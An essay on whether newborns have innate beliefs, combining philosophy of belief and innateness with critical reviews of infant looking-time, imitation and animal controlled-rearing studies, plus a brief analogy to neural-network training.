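# Do newborns have innate beliefs, and can evolution justify attributing them?

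## What does it mean to say that a newborn believes something?

When something touches a newborn's cheek, the baby will often turn its head towards the touch, open its mouth and start to suck. This rooting reflex helps the baby find the breast. A parent might say that the baby believes milk is there. Philosophers have long debated whether such a remark can be literally true, and developmental psychologists now debate it too. Since Darwin, the question has also involved biology, because natural selection shaped how newborns behave, and some philosophers think this history helps determine what a newborn's mental states are about.

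A newborn is a baby in the first 28 days of life, and an infant is a child in the first year, newborns included. A belief, as philosophers use the word, need not be a creed or a considered opinion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) it is the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, and the examples are as mundane as a coffee mug being on the desk. What the believer takes to be the case is the content of the belief. One person can hope for what another doubts, so the same content can go with different attitudes. The parent's remark therefore makes a claim about the baby's attitude (it is belief) and a claim about its content (that milk is there). It also runs four questions together:

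- Does the behaviour depend on an internal representation, meaning a state inside the baby that stands for how things are around it? A tap below the knee makes the leg kick without any such state, and rooting could be like that.
- If there is a representation, did the baby learn it?
- Is the representation a belief, or something simpler that carries information and steers the head?
- Did evolution give the state its content, so that it is about milk because of what rooting did for the baby's ancestors?

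Whether an animal represents something, whether that representation is innate, and whether it is a belief are separate questions, even for an ant. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes how a Saharan desert ant wanders over featureless ground until it finds food and then heads almost straight home. It keeps a running tally of its direction, which it reads from the sun, and of the distance covered, which it estimates from its steps. So the ant has a representation of where its nest lies. It acquired that representation on this trip, with machinery that it did not have to learn, but this doesn't settle whether the ant believes anything.

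There is little evidence on whether rooting involves representation. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) observed how five newborns and eleven 4-week-olds responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter's finger did. The newborns rooted more to the finger, and the older babies rooted more to their own hand. Rochat and Hespos concluded that babies have an innate ability to tell their own touch from someone else's. But five newborns is a very small sample, and there is a simpler possible explanation. When a baby touches its own cheek, it feels the contact in both its hand and its cheek. A circuit that damped the reflex whenever both signals arrived would produce the newborn pattern without any representation of a self.

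Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, expected to find the newborn pattern in 27 preterm babies who were on average about 29 days old, but they found the reverse. The babies spent 35.7% of the time opening the mouth or putting out the tongue when an adult guided their own hand to their face, compared with 24.9% when the adult touched them with a finger. However, an adult was involved in both kinds of touch, and the team recruited ten more babies after the first nineteen gave a result close to the threshold of significance, which makes false positives more likely. On this evidence, rooting probably varies with the source of the touch, which a simple reflex like the knee-jerk would not do, but this is far from showing that a baby has a thought about milk.

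### Four working marks of belief

Theories of belief differ over what a belief is made of, or whether it is made of anything, but they agree on much of what beliefs do. Four marks of belief are enough for this discussion.

A belief can be false. A baby who believes that the experimenter's finger will give milk is mistaken, because it gives none. But a reflex can also go off at the wrong moment without being wrong about anything, so calling the baby mistaken already assumes that its state has content.

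What a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, a baby who believed that milk was at its cheek but was already full should not turn towards it. Even if full babies did stop rooting, that wouldn't show that they had the belief, because hunger might simply switch the reflex on and off. It would be stronger evidence of belief if the same state guided the baby towards the milk when it was hungry and away from the milk when it wanted to avoid it.

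Beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. In *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, Rakoczy (2012) gives the example of someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, and so can come to believe q. He contrasts this with the information about deep grammatical structure that a speaker's brain uses to understand sentences. That information interacts with other information about grammar but with hardly anything else, and the speaker cannot use it to reason about other subjects, such as the weather. The philosopher Stephen Stich calls such states subdoxastic, roughly "below belief". If the newborn's state only links a touch on the cheek to a movement of the mouth, it looks more like the grammatical information than like a belief. To call it a belief, we would want signs that it also changes what the baby expects to see or hear.

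Finally, a belief responds to evidence. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in their entry on belief for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, say that people typically form the belief that it is raining because they have acquired evidence of rain. By the same standard, a baby whose cheek someone touches twenty times without any milk following ought to become less sure of milk. (Reflexes fade with repetition too, so the experiment would need a control in which the touches did bring milk.)

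Adults do not meet these marks perfectly. Some religious and political convictions, and some clinical delusions, barely change in response to evidence. Some philosophers conclude that responding to evidence is not part of what belief is, and others that these convictions are a different kind of state. Still others think the convictions are responsive to evidence, but that something such as the need to protect one's self-image masks this. Philosophers also disagree about how beliefs combine. On one model, a person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments, so revising one can leave a logically related one unchanged. It would be unreasonable to hold newborns to a standard that adults do not meet, so a state that shows three of the marks clearly and the fourth weakly can reasonably be considered a belief.

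None of the marks requires the baby to know what a belief is. The most famous infant experiments with "belief" in their name test whether children ascribe beliefs to other people, not whether they have beliefs themselves. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in one of two boxes. In some trials the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. In those trials, the children looked longer when she reached for the toy's real location, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) discuss the many later studies of this kind, and the view that babies are born with a system for reasoning about minds.

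Rakoczy distinguishes what such a child attributes to the woman from the state the child is in when it does so. The child might have a belief about her belief, or it might have some narrower state that registers her situation and directs the child's eyes. He thinks looking behaviour alone is too isolated, and too little under voluntary control, to show which. A child could believe that the toy is in the left-hand box without ever having considered what anyone else believes, so even if newborns do not ascribe beliefs to others, that is not evidence that they have none.

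The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that having a belief requires the concept of belief, including the idea that beliefs can be false, and that this concept requires language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gave little explicit support for this claim. Many developmental psychologists hold that children do not grasp that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. If they are right, Davidson's claim has the awkward consequence that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

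### What "innate" adds

The word "innate" has a bad reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reports that the biologist Patrick Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli counted 26 candidate definitions in the scientific and philosophical literature and thought eight were worth keeping.

The most useful definition of "innate" for newborns comes from Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who argues that babies start life with several systems of knowledge. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls a cognitive system innate if it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective informational encounters" with the things it applies to. She had earlier written of perceptual encounters, but people learn about many things from books or from being told, without ever perceiving them,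 and a baby may perceive a thing without getting usable information from it. She defines a system as learned if the learner's informational encounters with things in its domain shape it. This excludes changes in thinking caused by a blow to the head, since, as she notes, a concussion is not learned.

The philosopher Richard Samuels offers a rival proposal, that a trait is innate if psychology uses it in explanations but cannot explain how it arose. Biology may account for its origin, but learning, perception and inference do not. Carruthers gives the counterexample of a person whom brain damage has convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Psychology does not explain how that conviction arose either, yet the conviction is plainly not innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must emerge in the course of normal development. The philosopher J. Brendan Ritchie has replied that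 it is unclear what counts as normal. Depression is common in adolescents and often has no psychological explanation, but no one calls it innate. Ritchie's own view, which Carruthers adopts, is that "innate" just means "unlearned".

Spelke and Samuels can disagree about whether the same baby's readiness to suck is innate. Touraton and colleagues note that fetuses in the last third of pregnancy bring their hands to their mouths. Suppose that a fetus learned something about sucking from its own fingers and applied it at birth to the breast. Its readiness to suck would already be working when it first encountered a breast, which seems to make it innate by Spelke's definition. Samuels would have to call it not innate, because learning would explain it. Spelke could answer that the readiness applies to anything that reaches the mouth, including fingers, so the baby's first encounter with such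 an object came before the breast. Her definition therefore gives a clear answer only when we specify what the system is about.

None of these definitions equates "innate" with "put there by natural selection". Being a Darwinian adaptation is another of Mameli and Bateson's eight surviving candidates, and a trait can have some of the properties on their list without the others. Carruthers treats a trait's likely usefulness to our ancestors as evidence that it is innate, along with its universality and early appearance. Treating usefulness as evidence rather than as part of the definition seems right, because it leaves open whether a given unlearned state has the selective history that an argument from evolution would need.

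The phrase "innate belief" is also ambiguous in a way that goes back to a dispute in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke attacked the doctrine that principles such as "it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be" are in the mind from the start. He argued that young children are unaware of these principles, and that it makes little sense to say a truth is in a mind that has never been aware of it. If the doctrine's defenders meant only that children can come to know the principles, he argued, then every truth that anyone learns is also innate, and the doctrine is empty.

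Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (1704), answered that innate truths are in us as inclinations and dispositions. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already trace the figure of Hercules. Unlike a plain block, which can take any shape, this one is inclined towards Hercules, though it takes work to bring him out. Leibniz also denied that we notice everything in our minds, since at any given moment we aren't thinking of most of what we remember.

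Leibniz seems to have the stronger argument here, but his answer changes what the nativist is claiming. The encyclopedia article *Innate Ideas, Nativism* distinguishes a categorical reading, on which the newborn already has the belief, from a dispositional one, on which the newborn is built to form the belief in the right circumstances. Only the dispositional reading is plausible for rooting, since no one supposes that a baby believes before birth that there is milk at its left cheek. If the baby has such a belief at all, the touch brings it on, and before the touch the baby had only a readiness to form it. The categorical reading is more plausible for general assumptions, such as that things still exist when they are out of sight.

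### Selection, learning and training

Plato traced innate knowledge to a previous existence and Descartes to God. Cain observes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that nativists today look instead to natural processes such as evolution by natural selection. Selection requires that individuals differ, that parents pass these differences to their offspring, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. If babies who turned towards a touch on the cheek fed more reliably than those who did not, and the tendency ran in families, it would have become more common over the generations, without selection changing any individual baby.

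Learning alters the individual. Ritchie gives a deliberately minimal account of it, as any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz saw a close kinship between learning and evolution, because both fit a creature to its surroundings. A water flea that detects chemical traces of predators as it develops will grow armour, so its armour reflects information that it gathered itself. A person who carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene has some protection against malaria, and the gene's presence reflects that malaria was common where that person's ancestors lived. Lorenz's approach treats this as information too, acquired by the lineage through a sort of trial and error. The comparison is helpful as long as one remembers that no ancestor found anything out, and that the gene spread because people without it died of malaria more often.

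The third process is the training of an artificial neural network. Philosophers used to discuss thermostats and chess computers as machines that count as believers only on the most permissive theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry suggests that language models, networks trained to predict text, may qualify on a wider range of theories if they represent things in complex enough ways.

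Such a network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights, which usually start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. If p is the probability it assigned to the one that did come next, the error L is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. Gradient descent then calculates how a tiny change in each weight w would change the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest form, the new weight is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a network that predicts well.

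During fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, engineers adjust the same weights further, using smaller collections of example answers for the network to imitate, or scores that people or other programs give its replies. Training thus changes a single network step by step, as learning changes a child. But most training is usually over before the public uses the network, and in that respect a finished model is more like a newborn, which is born with its tendencies already in place.

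## What do newborns do in their first days, and what does it show?

Rooting shows something about how newborns respond to touch. To study almost anything else that newborns represent, psychologists measure where they look and for how long, because a baby a few hours old cannot point or reach accurately but can turn its eyes and head, and it looks at some things longer than at others. Most disputes in this field are about what a longer look means.

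### How a look becomes evidence

The simplest method measures preference. The experimenter shows two displays side by side, and an observer who does not know which display is on which side records where the baby looks. The experimenter swaps the sides for about half the babies, in case babies tend to look one way. If the babies as a group still look longer at one display, they can tell the two apart. If they look equally long at both, the test doesn't show whether they can, since they may see the difference but have no preference.

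Habituation experiments also test memory. Arioli, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) used one with newborns in Milan in *Newborns' Asymmetrical Processing of Order From Sequentially Presented Magnitudes*. A flickering star first drew the baby's eyes to the screen. The displays then repeated until the baby looked away for two seconds, which ended the trial. Babies look for less time as the displays become familiar. Once a baby's total looking time for three trials in a row had fallen to half of the total for the first three, the experimenters treated the baby as habituated and started the test, in which familiar and new kinds of display alternated. If the baby looks longer again at the new kind but still only briefly at the familiar kind, it has kept some record of what it saw and has registered that the new display does not match.

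This does not show which feature of the display the baby recorded. A baby who looks longer again when twelve dots replace four may have noticed the number, or only that the screen got brighter. Babies also sometimes look longer at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar. A longer look at one display can therefore show that they tell the two apart, but not which one was new to them, and this is a serious problem when the conclusion depends on it.

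A longer look can have very different causes. A reflex might turn the eyes towards a moving edge without the baby representing anything. The display might be salient, meaning its contrast, size or movement makes it easy to see even with a newborn's poor eyesight. The baby might have a template, a stored pattern that its visual system compares with what it sees. Or it might have an expectation about what is there or what will happen next, which the display can match or violate. Only an expectation comes close to a belief, so it is reasonable to start with the least demanding explanation and give it up only when a finding rules it out.

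### Faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes, before they had seen a real face, in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975). The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving face pattern than two scrambled versions of it or a blank. A reflex that turns the eyes towards anything moving cannot explain this difference, because the blank moved too. The result was controversial until 1991, when Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues replicated it in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. A further experiment in a second maternity hospital suggested that both the arrangement of the features and some aspects of the features themselves matter in the first hour of life.

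Salience might explain why newborns prefer some patterns to others. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss a precise version of this explanation, the linear systems model. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The picture's amplitude spectrum records how strong each set of stripes is, and its phase spectrum records where the stripes fall. According to the model, only the amplitude spectrum affects which patterns newborns prefer. Turning a picture upside down moves the stripes without changing their strength, so newborns should like an upside-down face as much as an upright one. But according to the review *Face Processing in Early Development*, newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half. The model cannot explain this preference because it depends on which way up the pattern is.

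Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed a template instead. They argued that babies are born with some information about the structure of faces, which guides where newborns look. They called this information Conspec, from "conspecific", a member of one's own species. A second mechanism, Conlern, learns what members of the species look like but does not influence where babies look until they are about two months old. This account would fit another finding by Johnson and colleagues, that babies' preferential tracking of faces declines during the second month.

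However, newborns prefer top-heavy patterns whether or not they look like faces. One proposed reason is that the part of the retina that receives the upper visual field is more sensitive. The review *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months infants no longer prefer top-heavy shapes in general, only faces. So the simplest explanation of the newborn result is a general bias towards top-heavy patterns. It could be ruled out if newborns preferred a face-like pattern to an equally top-heavy but lopsided one. Selection could have favoured either a general bias or a face-specific one, because the top-heavy things nearest to a newborn are usually faces.

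In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, a silent 70-second video with a real woman smiling on one side and a Newton's cradle, a row of swinging pendulum balls, on the other. The babies looked at the face for 32.0 seconds on average and at the pendulum for 24.8. Most of this difference came from the girls, who looked at the face for 33.2 seconds and the pendulum for 22.9. The boys' times, 30.9 and 26.5 seconds, did not differ significantly. The study set out to re-examine an earlier experiment with 102 newborns, in which girls had looked longer at a live face and boys at a mobile made of scrambled facial features. Newborns therefore prefer faces on average, but boys may not in every comparison.

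The babies' preference for the face in the video could come from a template or from salience. The two displays were the same size and moved at about the same speed, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they differed in colour, contrast, arrangement and kind of motion. A pendulum is repetitive, so some babies may have tired of it sooner. Showing the upright video beside the same video upside down would keep the colours, contrast and amount of movement constant. If babies still preferred the upright face, the only remaining explanations would be a template or a top-heavy bias.

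Even if newborns have a face template, it would not follow that they believe a face is there. The template account predicts that a baby will turn towards anything that matches, including three blobs on a piece of card, without any other change in the baby. It is even unclear whether a baby who follows the card has made a mistake. It has if the template stands for faces, but not if the template stands for three blobs in a certain arrangement. Looking times cannot show which the template stands for, because the baby would look in the same way in either case.

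To count as believing that a face is present, a baby would also have to expect things that go with faces, such as a voice from the same place. It would have to turn towards the face or away from it depending on what it wanted, and stop treating a card as a face if it never moved or made a sound.

The first of these is testable. Experimenters could show a face-like pattern on one side and an equally eye-catching pattern on the other, cover both, and then play either a voice or a rattle from one side. If babies looked longer when the voice came from the side without the face, but looked equally long wherever the rattle came from, a template that only steers the eyes would not explain the difference. Khan and colleagues used a smiling woman rather than a still face because earlier studies had indicated that an unresponsive face can distress infants. That distress may reflect a disappointed expectation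 of this kind, but it would be weak evidence of an innate belief unless it appeared within hours of birth.

### Number and order

In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues tested whether newborns can match the number of things they hear to the number they see. According to Arioli and colleagues, the babies first listened to sequences that all had the same number of syllables. Then, with the sounds still playing, they saw arrays with either the same number of items or a number that differed by a factor of three. They looked longer at the matching arrays. In experiments of this kind, newborns two or three days old can tell 4 from 12.

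Visual salience cannot explain this result, because which array the babies preferred depended on what they had heard. They must have related the sounds to the pictures, but they may not have done so by number, since a busy stream of sound could make a baby readier to look at a busy picture. Playing sequences of 12 syllables and then offering a choice between 12 items and 36 could test this, because a baby who only wanted a busy picture would choose the 36.

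Another experiment that Arioli and colleagues discuss suggests that newborns do not distinguish between different kinds of quantity. Babies first heard a short stream of beats while seeing a small shape, or a long stream while seeing a large one. They then reacted when the beats and the shape both increased or both decreased, but not when one increased and the other decreased. Their representations may be closer to a general idea of "more" than to an exact number such as twelve.

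Arioli and colleagues tested whether newborns notice the direction in which quantities change. They habituated babies to sets of white shapes that tripled in number at each step, such as 4, 12 and 36, and then showed them new numbers (5, 15 and 45) in the familiar order and in reverse. In the first experiment, the shapes shrank during habituation as their number grew, which kept the total white area constant. The 22 babies, on average 41 hours old, looked at the reversed order for 19.2 seconds and the familiar order for 16.3, a difference that was not significant.

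In the second experiment, the shapes were larger when there were more of them. Half of the 44 babies habituated to increasing sequences and half to decreasing ones. After increasing sequences, babies looked at the reversed order for 18.2 seconds and the familiar order for 10.7. After decreasing sequences, they showed no preference (14.9 and 15.3 seconds). In a third experiment, another 44 babies saw single shapes that changed only in size, and neither group preferred either order.

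Arioli and colleagues conclude that newborns can represent increasing order, but only when number and size change together. A simpler explanation is that the babies tracked how much of the screen was white. The white area grew ninefold at each step in the second experiment but only threefold in the third, so the third was a weaker test of size alone. If newborns noticed the order when a single shape grew ninefold at each step, we would not need to suppose that they had used number.

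The difference between increasing and decreasing sequences may also have a simpler explanation. Averaged over the two groups in the second experiment, babies looked at decreasing test sequences for about 16.8 seconds and increasing ones for 12.8. Newborns may generally prefer decreasing sequences, perhaps because these start with a large bright display, and also prefer whichever order is new. The two preferences would then add up after habituation to increasing sequences and cancel out after habituation to decreasing ones, which matches the results. If so, babies in both groups noticed the order. Testing babies who had not habituated to either order would show whether they generally prefer decreasing sequences.

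Arioli and colleagues suggest that the advantage for increasing sequences evolved because an object that appears to grow is often approaching and may be a threat. If newborns simply like decreasing sequences more, there may be no such advantage for evolution to explain.

### A partly hidden rod

An adult who sees a rod moving back and forth behind a box takes it to be one rod, although only the ends are visible. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke habituated 4-month-olds to a display like this, then removed the box to show either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had seen a single rod before and found the pieces new. Infants who had registered only the visible ends should have looked longer at the complete rod.

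Newborns did the opposite. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, tested 16 babies, on average 42 hours old, with a display designed to make the task easier. The box was low and stood well in front of the rod, and the rod covered and uncovered a dotted background as it moved. In the test, 13 of the 16 babies looked longer at the complete rod, which took up 66% of their looking time. Two earlier experiments with newborns had given the same result.

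Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, thought the babies might not have detected the motion. Bulf, in *Object Perception in Early Infancy*, explains that a newborn's eyes follow a moving object in jumps and lag behind it, so the baby may not notice that the two ends of the rod move together. Valenza and colleagues therefore used stroboscopic motion, in which the rod appears in one position and then in another without passing through the positions in between. Newborns with a mean age of 72 hours responded as if the rod was connected when it moved this way, but not when it moved smoothly. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, takes the need for stroboscopic motion as a sign that the processing happens in the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex.

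Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, found that newborns preferred the broken rod after seeing the ends of a rod move behind a box, even when the box was only an illusory shape suggested by its corners. Newborns had no spontaneous preference for either test display and did not prefer the broken rod when there was no box, so a liking for gaps does not explain the result.

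These controls make salience an unlikely explanation for the 2011 result, but a process within vision could still account for it. You may see one long rod behind a box even when you know there are two short ones. A newborn's visual system could fill in the gap in the same way without the baby expecting anything of the hidden part. Researchers could test for an expectation by stopping the top of the rod while the bottom keeps moving. A baby who took the rod to be one solid thing should look longer at this than at two visibly separate pieces making the same movements.

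The conflict with the earlier results also remains. Immature eyesight could plausibly explain the failures, but it could excuse any failure unless researchers establish independently what newborns can see. In *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008) still held that newborns perceive only the visible surfaces of moving, partly hidden objects. Eloisa Valenza worked on both positive studies, so a replication by another laboratory, with smooth and stroboscopic motion, would be particularly useful.

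### Imitation

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies between 12 and 21 days old copied adults who put out their tongue, opened their mouth, pushed out their lips or moved their fingers. In one of their two experiments, 12 babies had a dummy in their mouth while they watched, so they could not respond until the adult had finished. In 1983 they reported that 40 newborns less than three days old copied tongue and mouth movements. These results would be important if they held up, because a baby cannot see its own face. To copy a facial gesture, it would have to match something it sees with something it can only feel.

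The simplest explanation for this apparent imitation is that babies stick out their tongues when something interests them. Susan Jones found in 2006 that 4-week-olds did this more often when music was playing than in silence, although the music gave them no gesture to imitate. If an adult's moving tongue interests a baby more than other gestures do, the baby will seem to copy it. To rule this out, experimenters need to show that babies match several different gestures, making each one more often after seeing it than after seeing the others.

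Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues ran such a test in 2016. They followed 106 babies, testing them at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and found no evidence that the babies imitated any of nine gestures. In 2018, Meltzoff and twelve colleagues reanalyzed the data and argued that design flaws had hidden the effect. They found that the babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing an adult do so than after seeing the control displays. Oostenbroek's team rejected the criticisms. Even if the reanalysis is correct, it supports imitation only of the tongue gesture, which is the one that interest or excitement can most easily explain.

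In 2021 Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2016 study, combined 336 results from 33 samples of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the results varied widely. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but it was associated with which research group did the work. Davis and colleagues suggested that some groups may use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or that newborns may not imitate and flexible choices in collecting and analysing data may have produced the positive average. Whether newborns imitate is still an open question, so imitation is a poor basis for claims about what they represent.

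### Can looking times support these conclusions?

Newborns often fall asleep, cry or look away, so researchers lose many of the babies they recruit or test.

| Experiment | Babies analysed | Babies lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and pendulum (2026) | 130 | 70 | 35% |
| Partly hidden rod, smooth motion (1996) | 16 | 22 | 58% |
| Order, number only (2025) | 22 | 9 | 29% |
| Order, number and size (2025) | 44 | 17 | 28% |
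| Order, size only (2025) | 44 | 15 | 25% |

If babies drop out for reasons unrelated to the displays, the results still hold for calm, awake newborns. It is a bigger problem if one display makes more babies fussy than another, because the babies who remain are then a biased sample. Arioli and colleagues' second experiment offers some reassurance, because drowsiness or fussiness removed similar numbers from each group, five from the increasing group and six from the decreasing group. Khan and colleagues also excluded babies who had looked at one side more than 90% of the time or whose looks the observers disagreed about how to score. The sex difference remained when they put each of these groups back into the analysis.

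Small samples are a harder problem. Arioli and colleagues calculated that 14 babies would be enough for their second experiment by assuming the effect would be as large in newborns as in 4-month-olds. If it is smaller, their two negative results mean little. The babies significantly preferred the new order when number and size increased together, but not when number increased alone. However, the difference between these two preferences fell just short of significance (p = 0.061), so it is unclear whether adding size strengthened the preference.

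In *How we know what babies know*, Schmuckler and Adolph object to the looking-time method itself. Like Spelke, they were students of the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, but they accuse her of drawing rich conclusions from very limited behaviour. Looking-time studies reduce everything a baby does to a number of seconds, and usually support conclusions only about groups. Researchers accept a preference for either the new or the familiar as evidence that babies noticed a difference. When they write that infants were "surprised", they mean only that the infants looked longer, and infants' faces often show no surprise.

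Schmuckler and Adolph use the hidden rod to show what group averages can hide. Researchers who tracked 3-month-olds' eyes found that infants who had looked at the moving ends of the rod later looked longer at the broken rod, while infants who had looked at the box or the background did not. This difference is a clue to how infants come to see the rod as one object.

Spelke replies that infants explore by looking, and that their knowledge both guides this exploration and grows through it. She adds that her conclusions do not depend on looking alone, since studies of how infants reach for objects support all the findings about objects that she cites, and experiments on animals also support many findings. She thinks infants' knowledge is abstract rather than rich, and that their representations of objects do not even distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

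Reaching and eye-tracking provide good evidence about older infants, but weaker evidence about newborns. Spelke points out that newborns try to touch a moving object just beyond their reach, which shows that they perceive its distance and direction. But the object in those studies is in plain view, so the attempts are not evidence of how newborns treat hidden objects. The newborn findings on faces, number and the hidden rod all depend on looking or on turning to follow something. Eye-tracking, which was informative with 3-month-olds, is also hard to use with newborns. When Khan and colleagues tested their babies in 2024, they judged that no eye-tracker was suitable, because newborns cannot follow the calibration procedure and often do not open their eyes fully. Instead, three observers watched the videos and judged whether each baby was looking left or right.

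## How can we tell whether a newborn's behaviour was learned?

The babies who watched the face and the pendulum had already spent hours near real faces. Even the babies whom Goren, Sarty and Wu tested minutes after birth had spent months in the womb, where they could hear, taste, touch themselves and perhaps see a little light. To find out whether a behaviour depends on a particular experience, researchers would have to raise babies without that experience, which would be unethical. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) also point out in *Origins of Knowledge* that newborns see poorly and can do very little. They could therefore have an ability at birth that no test reveals.

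Versace and Vallortigara describe children between 8 and 16 years old who gained their sight through medical treatment after being blind from early in life. As soon as they could see, they saw the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions, in which surrounding lines make two equal lines look unequal. People evidently don't need years of visual experience to see these illusions. But unlike newborns, the children had spent years touching things and moving around.

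Researchers can test animals more directly through controlled rearing. They raise an animal from birth or hatching without a chosen kind of experience and see whether an ability still develops. If it does, the animal did not need that experience to develop it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have withheld something the animal needs to grow normally, and not just a chance to learn. Konrad Lorenz recognised this problem, as Senchuk (1986) explains in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*.

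### The visual cliff

The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built the visual cliff in the 1950s to study how animals perceive depth. A raised platform runs between two patterned surfaces, one a short step down and the other far below. A sheet of glass covers both sides just below the platform, lit so that it is invisible. An animal on the platform sees a long drop on only one side, but the glass prevents a fall and feels the same on both sides.

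Goats can walk almost as soon as they are born. Spelke reports that newborn goats began to move immediately when Gibson put them on the ground, but not when she put them on a small raised platform. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, no kid or lamb crossed to the deep side of the visual cliff, and those the experimenters placed there froze. These animals had had little chance to learn from falling, though they had been able to look around. Rats raised in the dark had no visual experience, and they still avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light.

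Kittens that had spent their first 27 days in the dark walked onto both sides at first. After about a week in the light, they avoided the deep side as reliably as other kittens. Yet the glass had held them whenever they stepped onto the deep side, so learning from the results of their steps should have made them bolder. Spelke concludes that depth perception is innate and that the kittens' eyesight needed time to adjust. Darkness probably held their vision back, since Versace and Vallortigara note that in rodents it prevents the visual cortex from maturing normally.

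Experience may still have helped the kittens in another way. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten of each pair walked and pulled the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things but only one controlled its own motion. Later, the kittens that had walked avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, while those that had ridden stepped onto either side about equally often. So although kittens do not have to learn that drops are dangerous, they may have to learn how their view changes as they move.

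Human infants usually refused to crawl over the deep side, even when a parent called them and tapped on the glass. But a baby who can crawl has had months of experience. The review *The role of locomotion in psychological development* argues that infants are not wary of heights when they first start to crawl. Mothers notice that, for a time, their babies would plunge off a bed or down a staircase if no one stopped them. Experience of moving around seems to help greatly in ending this period.

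Babies may perceive a drop long before they fear it. In 1970 Joseph Campos and colleagues found that 2-month-olds' hearts slowed when the babies were placed face down over the deep side. A slowing heart is usually a sign of interest rather than fear. If babies do perceive a drop before they fear it, a newborn goat's caution is a poor guide to how human caution develops, though it may be a better guide to how we come to see depth.

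### Chicks raised with light from below

Giving an animal misleading experience, as Wayne Hershberger did with chicks in 1970, is a more demanding test than giving it none. Because light usually comes from above, a bump tends to be bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and a dent the other way round. People rely on this so heavily that craters in an upside-down photograph of the moon can look like domes.

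Hershberger raised chicks in cages lit only from below, where bumps were bright at the bottom. He trained them to tell real bumps from real dents, then showed them photographs in which shading was the only clue to depth. The chicks responded as if the light came from above. They could not have learned this from the lighting in their cages, which would have led them to expect the opposite. Natural selection is a plausible source, because sunlight came from above throughout their ancestors' history.

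Some experiences might still change the assumption. In 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues shifted the direction from which human adults assumed light was coming by letting them touch shapes that contradicted their first impression. But the chicks kept their assumption despite everything they had seen since hatching, which is good evidence that they had not learned it. This also makes the assumption less like a belief, since beliefs respond to evidence.

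### Chicks and hidden objects

Domestic chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, and experimenters can hatch them in the dark and then control everything they see. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter and following it. In nature this is usually the mother hen, but it can be a red ball. Experimenters can tell which of two objects a chick treats as the one it imprinted on by watching which it approaches.

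In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) used imprinting to test chicks on the problem that the partly hidden rod poses for babies. They raised chicks alone with a red cardboard triangle. The chicks later preferred a triangle with a bar across it to a triangle with a section missing, although both showed the same amount of red. Chicks raised with the partly covered triangle preferred a complete triangle to separate fragments. Both groups behaved as if the triangle continued behind the bar, whereas the newborn babies in the 1996 rod experiment responded only to the visible pieces.

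The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks imprinted on a red ball can choose the correct screen when the ball is completely hidden. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara found that chicks take the size of the screen into account, as if they knew that a large object cannot be hidden behind a narrow screen. But according to the review, chicks as young as two days old pass some of these tests and fail others. They seem to find it harder to work out where a ball has stopped from the direction it was moving before it disappeared.

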